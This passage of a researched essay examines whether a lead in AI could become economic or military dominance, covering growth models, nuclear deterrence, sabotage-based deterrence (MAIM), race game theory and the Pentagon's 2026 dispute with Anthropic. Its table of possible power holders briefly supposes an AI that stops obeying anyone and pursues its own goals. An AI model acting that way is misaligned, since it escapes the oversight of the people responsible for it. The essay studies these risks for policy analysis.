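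Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ₁. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and two by learning from deployment alone. Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

The flywheel is rare in these results because hardware runs short, even though its condition is easy to meet. At the midpoints of the ranges without an explosion, βρ is 0.25 and λ₁λ₂ is only about 0.03. But once hardware is short, βμ is about 0.026 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is about 0.028, so the forces widening the gap and those closing it almost cancel. That probably explains why so many gaps were still small after 20 years.

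### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so he assumed an intelligence explosion (a positive λ₁) in about 62.5% of runs. A positive λ₁ also guarantees a widening gap, since the right side of both conditions is then zero or negative. His choice of range therefore guaranteed divergence in well over half of the runs.

About 2,500 runs had a positive λ₁, and 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so did. Someone who thought an explosion had a 20% chance could reweight the results and get about a 20% chance of a 100-fold gap, compared with 51% in the original mix. The reweighted figure still isn't a forecast, because the other values are also drawn from ranges chosen to cover many possibilities.

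In this model, "intelligence explosion" also covers much milder changes than the term usually does. With λ₁ at 0.05 and no help from deployment, the technology gap would take 14 years to double. In Sytsma's example of an explosion, λ₁ is 0.1 and the gap grows by about 0.14 a year, slightly slower than the flywheel when its data centers are full. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

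The top of the range may be too high for a different reason. Sytsma derived it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software, assuming that half of software progress matters and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup. This gives a gap that grows by about 0.5 a year, and a leader whose research was faster by a fixed factor would add that same amount every year. But the equation multiplies λ₁ by the gap itself, so the gap grows by more each year. At a steady 0.5 a year, the technology gap would still pass 100-fold in about nine years, provided the follower never automated its own research. If rivals stay only months behind, as they were in 2026, they will automate theirs too.

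The model also holds the λs fixed, though a follower may find it easier to catch up when it is far behind and has more to copy. Sytsma notes that letting the λs change in this way would turn endless divergence into a very large but limited gap. He also leaves out alliances, third countries and institutional responses, and assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. Because the model measures income and not military power, a government couldn't infer from even a 100-fold gap whether it could be coerced.

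The assumption that AI can substitute perfectly for people is less of a problem than it might seem. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes it by letting AI and people work better together than separately. Differences in AI deployment then matter less while people still do much of the work, but they regain their full effect as AI takes over more of it. Regulation, slow organizations and tasks that people want other people to do could all delay that shift.

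### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap after the leader had become five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives results for the strongest version of each.

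| Policy | Explosion: 100-fold gap averted | Average delay if not averted | No explosion: 100-fold gap averted | Average delay if not averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

The 11.5% figure reflects the assumed policy more than the nature of intelligence explosions. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, while explosion runs have values spread between 0 and 0.50. The policy can therefore make λ₁ negative in only about 12% of them, almost exactly the share it averts. The weaker versions lower λ₁ by 0.04 and 0.02, which can make it negative in 8% and 4% of explosion runs, and they avert 6.2% and 3.0%. Sytsma didn't test a policy that shut down most of the leader's AI research, which would lower λ₁ much further.

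"Averted" also means only that the gap stayed below 100-fold until year 20. Some of those gaps could still be growing.

Sytsma's advice to act early is sounder than these numbers. Strong denial averts about a quarter of the explosion cases if it starts while the gap is small. Part of the benefit of starting early comes from the 20-year limit, because a smaller gap needs more time to reach 100-fold. In his equations, the follower has the same power however poor it becomes, so the size of the gap doesn't affect whether a given policy can reverse it. In reality it probably would, because a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have less to offer the countries that make chips and equipment, and less money to replace any trade it lost.

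### When a delay becomes a gap

Many economists would expect AI to spread. Lee (2026) argues in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* that general-purpose technologies transform economies by spreading across industries and countries, and that early evidence suggests AI will do the same. Countries have lost technological leads before, as Britain did in machinery and the United States did in semiconductors. China also has the people to catch up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones.

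Incomes can diverge even as a technology spreads everywhere. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that new ones now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how much countries use them has widened. They attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to that gap.

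Low wages are one reason employers in some countries use few robots. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer in Seattle who pays that worker $65,000 a year saves $15,000, while an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 loses $48,000.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, calculates what a delay costs without assuming any loop between income and technology. AI raises growth gradually, and the follower gets the same boost *D* years later. While growth is speeding up, the leader is always further along the curve, so the income gap widens. Once both have the full boost, *B*, the gap stops at:

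income ratio = e^(B × D)

In the central case, annual growth rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years, and poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. This delay multiplies the ratio of richer to poorer countries' output by e^(0.16 × 10), or about 4.95. After that, the gap might stay the same, close, or keep growing if the boost to growth keeps increasing.

The formula can also be applied to two leading powers, which would have much shorter delays.

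| Delay | Income ratio if AI adds 16 points to growth | How fast the leader's economy must double to reach a 100-fold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.95 | Every year and a half |
| 1 year | 1.17 | Every 8 weeks |
| 8 months | 1.11 | Every 5 weeks |

The best argument against expecting one great power to dominate another economically is that a short delay in using AI creates only a small gap. If China used AI in its economy eight months later than the United States, even 18% growth would leave a gap of only about 11%. An enormous gap would require either growth far faster than any economy has achieved or something that stopped China from getting the same boost later.

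The country with the best models may not be the first to use them widely. Sytsma thinks China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the U.S. and Chinese economies, reaches a similar conclusion. In the simulation, the United States keeps its lead while AI assists human workers, but China gains ground once AI agents produce things on their own, because its agents multiply and improve quickly. That result depends on the assumed growth in agents, much as Sytsma's depends on λ₁.

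### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers what would happen if growth itself kept accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts with countries that don't trade or copy one another. AI lets each turn output into more labor, which produces more output, so larger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

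Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant that determines how strongly size increases growth. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 units of output and initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years, they have 600 and 100 units. A year later they have 1,500 and about 111, and the larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60% at the start to 93%.

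Davidson then asks what would change if countries traded. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter would be 200%, so he presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

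No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips is especially hard to replace. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy doubled every few months might accept that loss, because it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

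He finds copying a much stronger objection. American AI companies would earn more by selling to German factories than by refusing to, and those factories would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to make a large, coordinated effort against the interests of its own companies. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the Trump administration as preparing for "American AI dominance" by speeding up innovation and building infrastructure. Those policies might help the United States grow, but they wouldn't stop its technology from spreading.

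Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it worked hard to block copying, but he doesn't know whether it would. He thinks the most likely route is an alliance that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. An economic lead could also become permanent if whoever held it used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

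In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo disagreed, extending his argument about leaks to products. He said that if AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, a new product would be obsolete before engineers elsewhere understood it. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. They disagreed because Kokotajlo assumed that nobody else would have comparable AI for months, whereas Davidson expected other countries to buy or build it.

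Davidson accepts that followers might copy the leader too slowly during a six-month lead if software is improving rapidly. But he expects software progress to slow eventually, which would let followers build AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories then took years to multiply, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects software progress and the growth of robots and factories to overlap, with the leader controlling more than half of the useful economy before its rivals have equally good AI.

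A single company faces the same race against time. Davidson imagines one starting with $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, as Davidson originally estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that robots might multiply faster, because the company would have improved its AI much further by then, but he would still bet against it.

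The company would also need help from other firms. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with a competitor. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or stealing its data. Davidson doubts that theft would work, because ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in its employees' heads.

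The disagreement could narrow before anyone builds superintelligence. If the most automated factories and robot makers still need a year or more to double their capacity, a lead of a few months in AI should produce only a modest lead in income. If doubling comes to take only a few weeks and the leader keeps its best AI to itself, Kokotajlo's scenario becomes much more plausible.

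## Whether a lead could become military dominance

An economic lead takes years to build, and a rival that saw itself falling behind could go to war in the meantime. A military lead could bring dominance sooner, but only if the rival could not or would not retaliate, which would be very hard to ensure against a country with nuclear weapons.

### What dominance requires

Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as being both able and willing to halt every rival's progress. Some of those rivals have nuclear weapons, so the idea conflicts with mutually assured destruction. Under that doctrine, no country gains by attacking another that could survive the attack and do unacceptable damage in return. To win, an attacker would have to destroy the victim's weapons, stop them in flight, or prevent the victim's leaders from ordering retaliation. The threat of retaliation also fails to deter if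 those leaders would never order it, or if the attacker doesn't care what happens to its own people.

Some capabilities still work when everyone knows about them. A state can announce that it has nuclear weapons and may get its way through threats alone. But a rival that discovers a secret way into its military networks will close it immediately. Whoever has that access therefore can't threaten to use it, and gains nothing until they do. Pimpale expects secret capabilities to do more harm for this reason. He thinks both states and smaller groups could hold them, including an AI company whose government didn't know.

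Hiding a military advantage can also start a war that revealing it would have prevented. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a country might enter a confrontation because it doesn't know that its enemy has already compromised its systems, when it might have backed down if it had known.

### Aschenbrenner's case

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could become military dominance. Pimpale credits him with much of the idea's influence on AI policy. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a country the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, enough to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He also argues that robots would build factories that made more robots, so the leader could outproduce everyone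 else.

He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect a rival. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, and defenses built in huge numbers could stop whatever it fired. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of only months might suffice, because superhuman hacking could shut down an ordinary military before the leader had built many new weapons.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

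Whether a lead could become military dominance depends on how fast research goes, because the gap in research progress equals the follower's lag in calendar time multiplied by the speed of the leader's research. The table shows how many times faster than today research would have to be to produce a gap like the one in the Gulf War.

| Calendar lag | Speed needed for a 20-year gap | Speed needed for a 30-year gap |
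|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 times | 120 times |
| 8 months | 30 times | 45 times |
| 1 year | 20 times | 30 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 15 times |
| 3 years | 7 times | 10 times |

If a century of progress took ten years, research would be moving at ten times its old speed. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of progress, which would be enough for military dominance, as Aschenbrenner expects. But in May 2026 CAISI put China's best model only about eight months behind, which amounts to less than seven years of progress at the same rate.

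Even a 20-year lead in research might not be enough for military dominance, because the coalition that fought Iraq already had its better weapons when the war began. Its members had spent years building them and training people to use them, and then took about five months to assemble their forces in the region. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

### From a design to an army

A better weapon design has no military use until someone has built the weapon, tested it and taught people to use it. Pimpale summarizes critics who say that a superweapon might need a great deal of power and many physical experiments, and might not work the first time it was used for real. Suppose AI designs a weapon in a day, but building and testing it takes a year and fitting it into the armed forces takes another six months. A rival eight months behind would have equally good AI ten months before the weapon was ready,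 and could spend that time developing a defense.

Robot factories could shorten the delay, but how much depends on how quickly robots and factories can multiply. Davidson and Kokotajlo's disagreement about economic dominance is also mainly about that speed.

People who have run large military organizations tend to emphasize the delay in adopting AI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, and the interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is "wired shut". Another expert blamed slow adoption on a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that decision-makers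 hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

None of the interviewees was confident they could predict how AI would change security. They know a lot about how slowly armed forces change, but this slowness affects both the leader and its rivals. A rival that matches the leader's AI in eight months gains little if it needs five years to put new defenses in place.

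Hacking is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Chinese models were also furthest behind in hacking in 2026. A leader might therefore be able to paralyze a rival's networks long before it could defeat the rival's army. But the rival would start repairing its networks at once, so the leader would need a way to turn a few days or weeks of paralysis into lasting control.

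Defenders may have some idea what to prepare for. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to reach technologies that people have already thought of before it reaches ones they haven't. He cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. But he also expects an actor that wants to dominate to use the first method that works, since waiting would give competitors time to catch up. Defenders who correctly predict the weapon could therefore still have too little time to prepare for it.

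### Whether a nuclear deterrent would survive

Several countries rely on submarines because they are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the earlier pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have been deployed.

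Even if AI produced a century of progress, a rival that got equally good AI eight months later would be behind by less than seven years of progress at the old pace. The rival could also use its own AI to make its submarines harder to detect. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

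An attacker would also have to stop almost every retaliatory warhead. Suppose a country could retaliate with 400 warheads, and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

A government unwilling to lose even one city would want to be near the bottom row, but it could never rehearse the attack on the real target. The calculation changes if the warheads share a weakness. If they all depended on the same command system, one successful attack on it could stop them all. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that countries can keep nuclear command systems entirely separate from outside networks. It concludes that disarming a nuclear power before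 that country noticed and intervened would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly". With a lead of months, subnuclear dominance is much more plausible than a strategic monopoly. A country that had it could probably defeat any state that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and could put great pressure on the rest. But it couldn't safely force China, Russia or the United States to stop developing AI, so it wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage.

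### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American officials knew their monopoly would end but misjudged when. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might last 20 years, while some of the project's scientists expected it to last only three to five. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

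Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and some American officers favored a preventive war. The government did neither. It proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air.

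One reason for this restraint was that the monopoly gave the United States limited power. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States therefore probably lacked a decisive strategic advantage then, even on Bostrom's definition, which requires only the ability to achieve world domination.

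The 1950s are a better test of political will. By the time Eisenhower became president in 1953, the United States had many more bombs, and the Soviet Union still had few ways to reach American cities. A preventive war was more likely to succeed than it had been under Truman, but Eisenhower rejected the idea because of the number of people it would kill.

The American experience with the atomic bomb is a good reason to doubt that the first country with superintelligence could dominate at once. Like the first atomic bombs, that country's early weapons might be too few to win a war. The country might also misjudge how soon its rivals would catch up, especially if they had spies inside its AI companies, as the Soviet Union had inside the Manhattan Project.

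But AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design better weapons and build the aircraft to carry them, so it could help its owner overcome the shortages that limited the United States. AI might also make an attack much less bloody. A president would find it far easier to order an attack that disabled a rival's data centers and weapons without killing anyone than the one Eisenhower refused to order, so Eisenhower's restraint is weak evidence about what a future leader would do. An autocrat might have fewer scruples about either kind of attack.

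The shorter lead could make a leader either more cautious or less cautious. The United States had four years to decide what to do with its nuclear monopoly. A government with an eight-month lead would have less time to build weapons, but also less time to decide against using them.

### Rivals that act first

A rival that expected to lose everything might not wait to see what the leader does. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one permanently behind in AI. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because a war would be worse for it than falling somewhat behind. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country may see attacking the leader's AI program as the lesser evil.

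The weaker country's beliefs therefore matter as much as the facts. Suppose an attack would certainly prevent domination, and the weaker country rates the harm it would suffer at 30 points if it attacks and 100 if it is dominated. It should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. A misleading intelligence report that raised its estimate from 20% to 40% would lead it to attack, although nothing about the leader's AI had changed. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

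Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this danger to keep the peace, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, first by covert means, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physical attacks, so none would try. They argue that this standoff is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and no superpower would accept a rival gaining a monopoly on power. To keep it stable, they suggest making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

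The precedents cited are Russell's proposal and American discussions in the early 1960s about attacking China's nuclear program. The United States did not attack in either case. Israel did destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. History therefore offers much better evidence that states consider preventive attacks on powerful rivals than that they carry them out.

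RAND researchers have been the proposal's most persistent critics. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, evaluated it, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates several objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
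- There is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and intelligence about its progress would be too unreliable to start a war over.
- A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.
- Both sides would watch each other with something close to paranoia, and a misunderstanding could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

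The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than the others. A rival might need to damage only the few sites that can train the most capable models, and covert sabotage could be worthwhile without destroying anything. Delaying a leader with an eight-month lead by three months would remove more than a third of the time it has to turn that lead into weapons.

Monitoring is a harder problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers sabotage fairly feasible while training a leading model requires many thousands of advanced chips, because rivals can see such projects and interfere with them. But security would have to stop terrorists and criminals without stopping rival governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Rendall's two co-authors, suggests that better surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible, which would leave a worried state with only the more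 dangerous options.

An intelligence explosion driven by software would be especially hard to monitor. Satellites can reveal a new data center, but they can't show that an existing one has started producing much better algorithms. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a reply defending the proposal, accepts that verification needs more technical work and recommends pursuing that work aggressively.

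Mazarr also questions whether a sudden bid for dominance is likely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to be stronger in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. The pace of progress in 2026 fits this view better than it fits a leap within days. But steady progress can produce a sudden military advantage. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap in military planning, a move that looks attractive until several steps later. If one side's AI can plan seven steps ahead and the other's only six, that small difference could lead the second side into a seven-step trap that the first would see.

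Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government yet behaves as if it expects sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. That is reassuring for now, but Pruet and colleagues worry that uncertainty has produced a period of "false stability". Governments that have done nothing because they didn't believe in the danger could suddenly become frightened.

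### The race as a game

RAND researchers have also used game theory to study why countries might race or sabotage each other even when both would prefer not to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game that the United States and China play once. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both do so. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or the possibility of "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

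Another RAND model shows how such a result depends on the payoffs. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

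A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace raises its expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20 points. The table gives the resulting payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| United States | China | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
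| Normal | Accelerated | 30, 70 | 10, 50 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 50, although they would get 60 if both kept to the normal pace. When *c* is 30, each country does better by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, so cooperation depends on trust or on some way to check the rival's pace.

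Believing that a lead would bring military dominance makes cooperation harder. If the loser expects subjugation, *B* might be −100 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating alone then rises to 50 points, which outweighs the 30-point loss, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Leaders who tell their people that the winner takes everything therefore help to create a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the expected harm from a disaster does not affect when a country deploys AGI, because waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of one. The table helps explain this result, which holds in the RAND game once the rival has chosen to accelerate. The United States then gains 20 points by accelerating too, whether the loss from a catastrophe, *c*, is 10 or 30, because it bears that loss either way. The size of the loss matters only if both countries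 can hold back together, which makes verification more valuable than warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be.

Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support cooperation, whereas Root finds that it makes the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries earn something each round until AGI arrives, and cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI seems many rounds away. Suppose *c* is 10 and each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation requires the normal pace to earn about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 10 points.

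These games assume that both countries agree on the risks and rewards, but the United States and China may not. They also treat each country as a single player, although companies do most of the racing.

### Riding out the transition

A country could also try to make sure that losing the race would not be a disaster. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the United States. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appeared. The strategy, which is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it, draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

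Mazarr similarly recommends that the United States spread out and protect its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, preserve its ability to retaliate against any attacker, and promise not to attack China's AI projects. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to attack first.

Resilience addresses the cause of pre-emption more directly than sabotage does, because a country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack. The two approaches also conflict, because deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to be vulnerable. A government that protects its data centers weakens the threat meant to restrain it, and its rivals might take the new defenses as a sign that it is preparing to race.

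The main weakness of a resilience strategy is that defenses could quickly become outdated. If the leader's research were 30 times as fast as today's, a year-old defense might face weapons 30 years ahead of it. Some protections, such as keeping weapons in many places and off computer networks, would stay effective longer, but most would need constant improvement by AI nearly as good as the leader's. Mazarr's strategy therefore includes continued investment in AI. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor AI near the frontier would have to depend on an ally or on the leader's restraint.

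## Who would hold the power

An economic or military lead in AI would belong to whoever the AI obeys. That could be the company that built it, the company's government, a few people inside either, or a foreign state that stole a copy. If the AI stopped obeying anyone, the AI itself would hold the lead.

| Possible holder | What it controls | What it lacks | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
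| The developer | The newest models, the staff who build them, and many of the chips | Police, soldiers and legal authority | Its government notices too late or decides not to step in |
| The developer's government | Law, armed force and the territory where the data centers stand | Expertise, and a clear view of unreleased models | It takes control while it still can |
| A small group in either | The ability to give the AI orders | Legitimacy and public support | AI replaces the people who would have refused to help |
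| A rival state | A stolen model, and its own army and chips | The leader's staff and next model | It steals the model and then keeps up |
| The AI itself | Its own copies, and any systems it breaks into | Legal rights, and machines that run without people | It pursues goals of its own and nobody can stop it |
| Many parties | Separate systems of similar ability | An authority that can settle their disputes | Nobody gets far ahead, or the leader shares |

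### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence about whether a government can control an AI company comes from a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

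On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

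Hegseth's formal designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, but not that it may punish a company for criticism. She also pointed out that the threat to use the Defense Production Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated the company as a danger.

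Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (reported in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

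The courts could disagree partly because the laws differ. The law before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive, subversive acts, and that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits the department considered unreasonable.

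The judges also emphasized different facts about Claude. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Katsas relied on what Anthropic trains into a model before delivery, which had already caused Claude to refuse some government requests. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer may fully control how its next model behaves even if it has no control over the copy it has delivered.

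Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, makes the best case for the government's worry. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

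So far, neither side has been able to compel the other. The government could punish Anthropic within days, and the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But Hegseth did not get an unrestricted Claude. He never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to force a company to retrain a model. The government also still wanted the technology. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

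### The same dispute during an intelligence explosion

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. If one company were far ahead of the rest, the government would have no substitute, so the company could ask for much more. The government would also have a much stronger reason to take over the company.

A copy of Claude on a Pentagon network doesn't change after delivery. If research ran at ten times its old speed, a six-month-old copy would be behind by as much progress as used to take five years. A company could leave its own government with obsolete AI just by not delivering the next version.

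Courts would probably be too slow to settle the matter. Lin ruled six months after Trump's order, and the appeals court took almost seven. In an intelligence explosion, whichever side acted first might have won before a judge could rule.

The government's main remaining advantage is physical force. Officials who knew which data centers mattered could shut them down quickly, much as the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Using a seized system would be harder, because the government would need passwords and cooperative engineers, unless the AI could do the engineers' work and would follow its new owner's orders.

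In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) suggests that security concerns would push the leading companies into partnerships with the state, and recalls that Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. Partnership seems more likely than open conflict, because the company has the expertise and the government has the legal authority and the army. But even in a partnership, a handful of people could decide what the AI does.

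### Seizing power with very little help

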